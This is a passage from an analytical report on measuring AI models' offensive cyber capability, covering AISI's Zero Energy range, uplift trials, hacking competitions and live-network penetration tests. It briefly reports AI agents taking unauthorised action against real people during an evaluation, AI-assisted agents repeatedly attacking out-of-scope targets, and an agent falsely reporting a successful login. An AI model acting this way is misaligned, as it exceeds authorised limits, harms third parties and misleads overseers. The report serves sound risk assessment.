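The length of the current horizon is much less certain. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. If a model never fails the longest tasks, the test can't measure how long a task it can handle. AISI kept the token limit low partly for this reason, so the horizons understate what the models can do with a normal token budget.

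A long horizon on self-contained tasks also doesn't mean that a model can complete an intrusion of the same length. Mythos Preview never failed a task of eight hours or more with 2.5 million tokens. On The Last Ones, which AISI estimates at 14 to 20 hours, even the newer version failed 4 of 10 attempts with 40 times as many tokens. The Last Ones is longer than any of the tasks, so length may explain some of the failures, but the model also had to choose its own route and carry information from one machine to the next.

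### Zero Energy

AISI's next major result came from Zero Energy, a range that simulates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, calls it the institute's hardest range to date.

The designers of earlier ranges planted a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, so AISI didn't know in advance whether the task could be solved. This removes one of the main differences between a puzzle and a real target.

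*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network had separate systems of accounts and permissions for the corporate, management and research departments. Its protections included single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that looks for and blocks malicious activity on individual machines).

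The model started on a separate machine connected to the network but had no login details for the network. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, which it proved by recovering a particular protected credential. AISI gave it this objective and no further guidance.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
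|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Counting it as a failure would lower the model's success rate to 92%, which makes little difference to the result.

The two Astra models were therefore about equally reliable on this network, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long and cost about 40% as much. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines used that time, but a typical run took almost three times as long.

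Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it. A comparison with human attackers would need people to attack the same network under the same conditions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. OpenAI had released it only in July, so the change from no successes to success in every run happened within months. That change could reflect a leap in skill, a moderate improvement at many steps, or the ability to do one step that had blocked the older model, and counting completed runs can't show which.

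According to AISI, the Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the protected services, testing them with experiments, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, but those had planted routes and so required less original research. Some of the change may therefore come from the test rather than the models.

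By the bound for small samples, 12 successes in 12 runs support a true success rate above about 78%. That rate applies only to this network, because all 12 runs attacked the same design. If Zero Energy had a single weakness that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably find, every run would succeed, and we would still know little about how many other networks have a comparable weakness.

### Which way the test conditions push the result

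Whether a test condition makes Zero Energy's result too high or too low depends on what a reader wants to estimate. The hardest and most useful thing to estimate is how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against a well-run company's real network.

The safeguards were switched off to measure the model's ability, so their absence doesn't bias that estimate, but it does make the result too high as an estimate of what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk security help and reserves a more permissive version for approved users. This difference may not last, because the NCSC expects openly downloadable models to reach a similar level of cyber capability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards.

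A network misconfiguration made the attack easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. AISI compares this starting point to an assumed compromise, in which the attacker already has a foothold inside the network, although the models still had no login details.

The result is therefore too high by an unknown amount for an outside attacker, but the error matters much less for one who already has a foothold, for example through a stolen laptop. The error also weakens AISI's conclusion that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. AISI based that conclusion partly on the models carrying out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, but the error let them skip part of the beginning. "No planted route" accurately describes AISI's intentions, but the finished network had an accidental opening.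 Real networks have such openings too, so the error doesn't make Zero Energy unrealistic, but it does make it a poorer test of a correctly configured network.

AISI had also turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation. One was Credential Guard, which helps keep login secrets from an attacker who has taken over a machine. Turning the protections off either made the attack easier or made no difference, and it would take a rerun with them on to tell which. This matters because login secrets are important in attacks that spread through a network, and the goal of the test was to recover one.

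The software also lacked recent patches. It dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, so the models could have used flaws that a company with current updates would have fixed. This raises the estimate for such a company, but hardly at all for one that is routinely two or three months behind. The models had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't look up newer patches to find flaws in the older software.

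A small network offers an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. Zero Energy had no cloud services, forgotten old machines or real users, each of which can give an attacker an opening but also adds to what the attacker has to understand. AISI acknowledges that a network without cloud services is unusual today. The range's small size makes the result less applicable to a typical company, but it is unclear whether the success rate there would be higher or lower.

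The test stopped at administrative control, which puts an attacker in a strong position to steal files or demand a ransom. Those further steps take time and can attract attention, so the 12 successes overstate the number of runs that would have ended in harm.

Several other conditions make the result too low. The models worked without human help, and AISI says that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve performance. A real attacker would also have internet access. AISI used to provide it in some tests to match an attacker's tools, but tightened its controls after agents took unauthorised action against real people during an evaluation (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

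AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because of these limits on the models. This holds for the range itself, where a better-equipped attacker should do at least as well. But GPT-6.2 Astra might succeed less often against a real company, whose network may have current patches, the Windows protections missing from the range, and staff who respond.

The last of these is probably the largest difference. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, and AISI says the result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, during which nobody could disconnect a machine or change a password.

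NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the progress as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks. But as quoted by KBY Technologies, the NCSC doesn't consider the result itself proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thinks the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards, and that defenders could probably detect such attacks. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but Zero Energy didn't test whether defenders could detect the attacks.

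### What to measure when someone is defending

A test with defenders needs to record more than whether the model reached its goal. These measures separate the main ways in which a defence can work or fail:

- *Alerts raised* is the number of warnings that the attack causes security software to produce.
- *Time to detection* runs from the model's first hostile action until a defender recognises an attack. An alert that nobody reads doesn't count.
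- *Time to removal* runs from detection until the attacker has lost all access.
- *Goal reached before removal* is the share of runs in which the attacker succeeds in time.

The final measure is closest to operational capability, and the others help explain its result. If a model reaches its goal despite setting off dozens of alerts, the defenders may have responded too slowly, whereas a faster response wouldn't help against a model that sets off none.

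Testers can count alerts without employing a security team by running detection software during an attack or on the logs afterwards. They can't measure the final item that way, because real defenders change the network as they respond, and the attacker has to notice and adapt.

Zero Energy's times give a rough idea of how fast defenders would have to respond. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs was 15.4 hours, so a team that removed every intruder within six hours of the start would have stopped more than half of them, but not the fastest one. This assumes the model would work at the same speed with defenders present. It might slow down to avoid attention, or an attacker might run several copies to finish sooner.

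Defenders also change the arithmetic of retries. Suppose again that each of 32 steps has an even chance of success and that the model can retry without limit, but now each failed try has a probability d of getting the attacker removed for good. The chance of completing the attack is:

(p / (p + (1 − p)d))^n

Without defenders, d is zero and the model always finishes eventually. If one failure in a hundred leads to removal, it finishes 73% of the time. This falls to 53% at one in fifty and 5% at one in ten. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why success on an undefended range is a poor guide to success on a defended one. The risk of removal hurts a model that relies on repeated attempts much more than one that is usually right the first time.

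AISI could get some indication of how models would fare on a monitored network by counting the failed actions before each success in its existing runs. Two models that both solve Zero Energy every time could have very different chances of success on such a network.

### Tests that include a defence

Most published tests of AI attacks against defences use automatic barriers. *PACEbench* (2025) placed web application firewalls in front of some of its vulnerable websites, and none of the seven models tested got past them. That result is out of date for current models, and it covered only one kind of defence. A web application firewall blocks or admits requests according to its rules, but it doesn't investigate suspicious ones or look for the attacker elsewhere in the network.

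Attack-and-defence CTFs add an opponent. Each side runs vulnerable services, which it repairs while trying to break into the other side's. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' success rates of 20–40% come from contests of this type. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025) ran AI agents on both sides in 23 such contests. Attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time, while defending agents patched a flaw 54.3% of the time.

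The defenders' lead largely disappeared when the study used stricter definitions of success. Only 23.9% of defences also kept the service available, and only 15.2% prevented every intrusion as well. Which side seems to be ahead depends on whether a defence that breaks the service it protects counts as a success. These contests are useful for studying a race to exploit or repair flaws, but the defender knows from the start that an attack is coming, whereas a company's security team has to pick out an intruder from the normal activity of its staff.

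Irregular tests the attacker's side of detection more directly, with isolated tasks that include evasion, or avoiding security measures. It reports that the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, barely improved on evasion, averaging 52% compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws.

This is the best published sign that stealth may be improving more slowly than exploitation. Weak stealth could matter a great deal in a long attack, because an attacker can't always retry after being noticed. If an intrusion required five independent acts of evasion, each with a 52% chance of success, all five would succeed only 4% of the time. However, the comparison covers two models from one developer, and Irregular's tasks may be harder or easier than evading a particular company's defences. Many companies' defences are also weak enough that an attacker doesn't need much stealth.

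Exercises with human attackers show how much real defenders vary. CISA sends its own specialists to attack organisations that have agreed to a test. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (August 2026) reported on two such exercises. The specialists gained control of the central system of accounts and permissions at both organisations, but only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

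The exercises suggest that a network with a security team isn't necessarily well defended. However, two organisations are far too few to estimate how often security teams fail, and no AI model carried out these attacks. If AISI added a security team to Zero Energy, the result would depend heavily on that team's skill, so testers would need to describe the defenders as carefully as they describe the model. Having human specialists attack the network against the same team would give a baseline.

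AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy supplied part of this, but AISI has not yet published a result in which anyone responds to the attack. Irregular's evasion scores come from isolated tasks, so they can't substitute for such a result.

Several things that determine the outcome of a real intrusion therefore haven't been measured for the strongest models. AISI hasn't published how many alerts the Astra models would have raised, or how many of those alerts a busy team would have investigated. It is also unknown whether the models would recognise that defenders had found them, change their approach and regain access after being removed. Defenders may also use AI, which could help them detect intrusions sooner, and a test against people alone wouldn't capture that.

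The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, according to Thesis9. That will separate the difficulty of breaking in from the difficulty of moving through the network afterwards. The new version won't measure whether the model can outpace or avoid a security team unless AISI adds one.

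## Testing people who have the model's help

A range test like Zero Energy shows what a model can do alone, but not how much the model changes what people can do, an effect known as uplift. A beginner with a capable model may ask for the wrong thing, misread the answer or give up. An expert may gain little because the model only does work the expert could already do. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial.

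### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, then randomly assign each person to a group with the model or a control group without it. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or enthusiastic than those who don't. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, so a large gap in results probably comes from the model.

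Both groups get the same task, target and time limit. The control group can usually search the internet, since a real attacker without AI could do that too. The simplest measure of uplift is then:

success rate with the model − success rate without it

An autonomous test can't supply this number because it doesn't show how well people do without the model. Suppose a model working alone solves a task nine times in ten. It adds little if 85% of the people of concern could already do the task with a search engine, but a great deal if almost none of them could. A model that always fails alone may also provide uplift if a person can do the one step it can't.

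In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials, in fields including biology and cybersecurity. Recruitment was a recurring problem. Researchers can't recruit criminals or spies, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different.

It is also hard to keep AI away from the control group in an uplift trial, because participants may need only to open another browser tab to use it. Some researchers hand out restricted laptops or block websites. Others offer an amnesty afterwards, so that participants can admit to using AI and the researchers can exclude their data. Participants also know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

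The model can change during a trial. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model had started refusing many more requests after an update. If the change reaches everyone at the same point in their work, the comparison between the groups may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a model that changed partway through. If some participants finish before the change and others start after it, their results aren't comparable.

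A trial also has to limit what participants can attempt, so finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others. The same interviewee worried that the laboratory targets might not be realistic, and asked "who cares about the uplift that's given" if they aren't.

### RAND's trial for the UK government

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run an uplift trial on people who weren't expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had access to AI. RAND also divided everyone by skill into novices and technical participants, some of whom had a background in security.

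The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The main outcome was whether a participant completed each of three attack chains. Participants had up to eight hours. Those with AI used it as a chatbot. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Difference with AI | Novices | Technical participants |
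|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could plausibly have produced them. The differences in speed weren't significant either.

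Another weakness of the speed ratios is that they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but not the finishers. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, they probably took longer than the other finishers, and the ratio would understate how much AI sped up any one person.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every stage. This could matter outside the laboratory, where many would-be attackers presumably give up early. But the trial provides little evidence that the models helped novices get from starting an attack to completing one.

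The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people could get from 2025 chatbots with safeguards on, which is less than the models could have given.

### Why an 18-point gain can be insignificant

An 18-point gain sounds large, but a small trial can't measure it precisely. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between two success rates is:

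(a − c) ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n + c(1 − c)/m)

Here a is the success rate of the n people with AI, and c is the success rate of the m people without it. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.

For illustration, suppose there were 50 novices in each group, and that 29 finished with AI (58%) and 20 without it (40%). These are invented numbers, not RAND's, chosen to give the same 18-point difference. The calculation is:

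0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/50 + 0.40 × 0.60/50) = 0.18 ± 0.19

The interval runs from about −1 to +37 points. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes 30 points, which would be an alarming effect. The result therefore does not show that there was no uplift.

If the true rates were 58% and 40%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 45% of the time. Raising that to the conventional 80% would take about 117 novices per group, or 234 in total, which is more people than RAND recruited at all skill levels. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45%, like the 5-point gain for technical participants, would take about 1,500 per group.

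The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker, because it combines the uncertainty in both groups' gains. Aguirre and colleagues therefore say there is limited evidence that novices benefit more.

More participants might not have helped much on the harder chains. When almost everyone fails in both groups, a trial has few successes to compare, even if AI brought many people closer to finishing. Even a low completion rate can matter if many people try. If AI allowed one novice in a hundred to complete an attack, a trial with 78 people in each group could easily miss the effect, but 100,000 novices trying the same thing would produce 1,000 new attackers.

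### The retest with agents

RAND then ran the same challenges without the participants. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened mostly to deal with stalled processes.

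These included the challenges that almost no one in the trial had solved. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that attacks that neither novices nor technical users could carry out in 2025 had become accessible to anyone who could install Claude Code.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month after the trial ended. By the time RAND published the trial's findings at the end of May, tools that could do the whole task had been on sale for months. The trial may have accurately measured what people could do with 2025 chatbots, but its results were already a poor guide to what people could do with the latest products.

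The models in the retest were newer, and they could also run commands themselves instead of advising a person. The retest therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better models. The distinction may not matter much to a government worried about misuse, because the public got both changes. It matters more for forecasting, because a participant in late 2025 could also have used a coding agent, so the trial's chatbot set-up may have understated the risk even then.

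The retest is also not an uplift trial. RAND's researchers had designed or studied the challenges, so they knew what a solution looked like. No novice took part, so the claim about novices was not tested directly, though it is a reasonable inference from how little the researchers had to do. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, although chatbots can help with that too.

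In one run, a model found and used the progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack. Leftover progress can also easily spoil a test like this, so testers need to reset the target between runs if they want to know what each model can do from the start.

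A finding of no uplift applies only to the tools tested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.2% of novices with models that excelled on biology benchmarks completed a core laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

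Sperisen and colleagues think the challenges will also soon stop being useful, and that future tests will need active defenders, which even Zero Energy lacked.

### A trial with an agent on both sides of the comparison

A more recent study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested people with an agent, people without one and the agent alone. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Matching makes a small trial more informative because it prevents one group from getting most of the experts by chance.

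Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The AI group used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Yu and colleagues chose partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. Participants reported whatever weaknesses they could demonstrate, rather than capturing a flag, and experts scored each finding by severity.

| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
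|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Got a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. The rates of reaching the internal network with and without AI differed by 50 percentage points. If we ignore the pairing, the same formula as before gives a 95% interval of about 24 to 76 points. A trial with only 40 people can therefore give a clear answer when the effect is this large.

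The best score nevertheless came from someone without AI. The group without AI also made 16 findings that everyone in the AI group missed, 11 of them high-severity or critical. AI greatly raised the typical result, but it didn't replace everything a skilled person could do.

The agent alone scored better than the average person with AI, but it never got a finding on the internal network. Yu and colleagues take this to suggest that people and models can achieve things together that neither achieves easily alone. The scores of people with AI support this, but the agent was run only once. If it had the same 65% chance of getting inside as a person with AI, a single run would still fail 35% of the time. Several more runs would have made the comparison much stronger.

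The records list 1,131 human interventions across the 20 assisted tests. In almost half of them, people told the agent what to do next. Interventions were most common after the agent had gained some access and was trying to extend it, and 31% came at this stage.

Another 243 interventions restricted or stopped the agent's work, often to keep it within the agreed limits. The AI group still made 505 attempts on out-of-scope targets, compared with 8 in the other group. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505. Excluding those four and their partners, 11 of 16 people with AI went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 without it. This is a serious drawback of using AI for a company that hires testers. A criminal has no agreed scope and could skip the work of enforcing one, so the trial may slightly understate how much AI would help an attacker.

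### Competitions without random assignment

A competition can supply far more participants than a trial. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* analyses NeuroGrid, a 72-hour CTF that the security training company held in November 2025. It compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams of AI agents under human supervision, counting only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. Among these, 87 AI teams (72.5%) and 441 human-only teams (46%) solved at least one challenge.

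The teams in NeuroGrid chose for themselves whether to compete with AI. People who set up an AI agent for a competition may be more skilled or more determined than the average entrant, and they may have paid for better tools. The AI teams did better, but the results can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of who used it.

The size of the advantage also depends on the calculation. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and the human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Including teams that solved nothing lowers the averages to about 20% and 7% and raises the ratio to about 2.7. Hack The Box's headline figure is 3.2 because it calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages the ratios, which gives a hard challenge that few teams solved as much weight as an easy one.

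The advantage shrank among stronger teams, from 3.2 across all teams to 2.3 in the top 10% and 1.69 in the top 5%. This fits the idea that AI helps weaker people most. But if the top 5% was taken separately from each side, it contains only about six AI teams. The advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, at 3.89, and fell to 2.97 on hard ones.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, which is good evidence that the best people were still ahead of the best AI teams in that contest. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because there were 958 human teams and only 120 AI teams, and the best team from the larger group would tend to win even if both groups were equally good.

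Two accounts disagree on whether AI teams were faster overall. Hack The Box compares successful teams' median times on each challenge and reports that AI teams were 43% faster overall and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* agrees about the top teams but reports that AI teams overall were marginally slower on average. Both could be true if a few AI teams took a very long time, because slow teams raise an average much more than a median. Either way, the comparison covers only teams that succeeded, so it has the same problem as RAND's speed ratios.

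### Measuring progress and understanding

Another way to deal with low completion rates is to measure how far each person gets. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied "script kiddies", low-skill attackers who rely on other people's code. They built eight tasks, had experts confirm that each step was feasible, and compared novices who had code from mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet.

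Across 38 novices and 101 attempts, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant even though the study was much smaller than RAND's trial. Counting steps uses information from people who failed, which a count of completed attacks ignores. But an extra step doesn't necessarily bring anyone closer to causing harm, especially if the next one is much harder.

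A second, less certain analysis estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%. A chance of 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to having only eight tasks. Both analyses suggest that the code helps, but whether the effect is statistically significant depends on which analysis is used.

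Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained the most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since someone who does badly on one task through bad luck will usually do better on the next, with or without AI.

*Decompiling the Synergy* found the same pattern in reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a program does without its source code. EURECOM, a French research institute, ran the study with Arizona State University and the University of Padua. The 24 novices and 24 experts each solved one challenge with AI and another without it. Because everyone worked both ways, differences in skill between people affect the comparison much less than they would with separate groups.

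Novices understood programs about 98% faster with AI, which brought them to the speed of experts. Experts had no significant gain overall. AI helped them recognise well-known algorithms two to three times faster, but they spent much of the saved time on the unfamiliar parts of the program.

In about a fifth of the sessions, the AI's suggestions led people to pursue something false, such as a flaw that didn't exist. They then spent up to twice as long on the relevant code, and experts often followed these false leads too. The feature that looked for vulnerabilities was the only one linked to worse understanding. These results come from AI assistants older than the agents that found new flaws in Firefox and V8, so they may have little bearing on current models. They do show that false leads waste people's time as well as the model's, which an autonomous test would miss.

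### Objections to uplift trials

A common objection is that paid volunteers may stop trying when a task gets dull, while a criminal who expects a large ransom may continue for weeks. Yu and colleagues paid every participant 1,000 yuan for completing the study, however well they did. Researchers could instead pay large bonuses for success to give participants more reason to persist.

Weak motivation reduces success in both groups, so the measured difference between them could be too small or too large. A determined attacker might get more out of a model by asking again after every failure, but might also have learned the skill without one. In RAND's onboarding effect, part of what the model provided was motivation, and a trial of people who were already determined would miss that part of the uplift.

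Training time raises a similar problem. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects little uplift for people who have never used AI, but thinks the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can narrow that gap with a short introductory course, and they can record each person's experience with AI and balance the groups. But an afternoon's trial can't show what people will achieve after using a model for a year. For a fair comparison, the control group would also need a year to learn how to carry out attacks without the model.

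The weakness of RAND's trial was low statistical power. Matching participants, testing each person with and without the model, and counting partial progress can partly remedy this by getting more information from the same number of people. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using staged product releases, in which some customers get a new model before others for reasons unrelated to their skill. This can provide many participants cheaply, but it is easier to imagine for office work than for attacks, which customers are unlikely to let anyone observe.

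Whether to leave a model's safeguards on depends on what the trial is for. A trial with safeguards on, such as RAND's, estimates what an ordinary customer could do. That increasingly differs from what the model could do, since Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) found by October that every leading US developer it tested restricted models from carrying out attacks on their own. A trial with safeguards off estimates the help available to someone who gets around them or uses a downloadable model without them. Testing both versions against a control group could measure how much the safeguards reduce uplift, but splitting the same number of participants into three groups would make the estimates less precise.

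The most fundamental objection is that uplift means little once an agent carries out most of the attack. If a model can complete an attack after one simple instruction, a novice with the model will succeed about as often as the model does, and an autonomous test is a cheaper way to measure that rate. People can even make the result worse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of biology tasks done on a computer, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, but that models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

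This is a good reason not to treat a small measured uplift as a limit on the danger. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the hacker in a June 2026 case as a beginner whose agents did all the legwork. That case and RAND's retest both suggest that little skill may be enough.

Trials with people can still measure things that autonomous tests can't. A novice has to obtain the tool, get past any refusals, choose a target and recognise whether the attack worked, and could fail at any of these even with an excellent model. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that experienced people can direct an agent towards goals it might not reach alone. A useful trial in 2026 would therefore differ from the one RAND ran in 2025. It would give novices and experts a current agent and a goal, include runs of the agent alone, and record where a person's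 involvement changed the outcome. The results may differ by type of attacker, because each type lacks something different.

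## Comparing test results with attacks on real systems

Researchers use cyber ranges and trials to estimate what attackers could do, and they can check those estimates against attacks on real systems. If an agent breaks into an operating company, there is no doubt that the target was realistic.

Evidence from real attacks is much weaker on how often attacks work. Suppose a security firm reports that attackers used AI-written code to break into three companies. The attackers may have tried four companies or four thousand, so the three cases don't give a success rate. Attackers rarely publish their failures. Victims miss some intrusions, and when they notice one, they often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the code.

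The people who publish reports also have interests that could bias them. AI developers benefit from appearing to have powerful models and to be good at catching misuse. Security firms sell protection, so they benefit when attacks seem more threatening. A victim may prefer to blame an unusually capable attacker rather than an ordinary mistake.

AI attacks look rarer than they are when successes go undetected, and more reliable than they are when failures go unreported. These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. Authorised tests on live systems avoid much of this problem because the researchers know about every attempt.

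### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professional testers attack a large university's computer science network. The university scanned the network, which had about 8,000 machines, for vulnerabilities every month. The agents and testers all started with student-level accounts, and the comparison covered up to ten hours of work.

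The researchers built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate component checks findings before submission. They ran one configuration with GPT-5 alone and another with a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also tried existing scaffolds, including Codex and a simpler research scaffold called CyAgent.

Each valid finding earned points for severity and technical complexity, with more credit if the tester exploited the flaw instead of just confirming it. The table shows some of the results.

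| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed-model configuration beat nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings, so its high rank doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring system. But Lin and colleagues scored only one run of each configuration, and they acknowledge that the samples were too small for statistical tests.

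False positives were the agents' clearest weakness. Two of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had only sent it back to the login page. A company that hires testers has to spend time checking such claims, and an attacker may waste hours on a plan that depends on access the agent never had.

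The cost figures are easy to misread. In their abstract, Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 configuration used GPT-5 alone and outscored only half of the professionals. The second-place configuration cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional.

The agents look somewhat cheaper per valid finding. At those hourly rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid finding with GPT-5 alone, $66 with the mixed models and $87 for the average professional. These figures leave out the cost of the person who watched every agent session and the people who checked the findings. They also use an average salary for the professionals, although the study paid each of them $2,000.

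The choice of scaffold also made a much larger difference on the live network than on a CTF benchmark. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the exercises with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. ARTEMIS mainly helps a model plan and keep track of long tasks, and short CTF exercises require little of either.

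The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw behind a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use. But both ARTEMIS configurations broke into an older server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load its page. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 configuration hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them.

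Every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access. A competent attacker may therefore be able to break into a network within a day or two, even if it has routine scanning and strict patching. A model that fails on a range experts built to be difficult would not necessarily fail against most organisations.

The study used a live network, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so it did not test a normal defence. The models are also old now, as they all predate Claude Opus 4.6. Yu and colleagues' 2026 trial is a partial successor, with a newer model and more people, but its participants attacked copies of a network instead of one in everyday use.

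### What happens to flaws that AI finds

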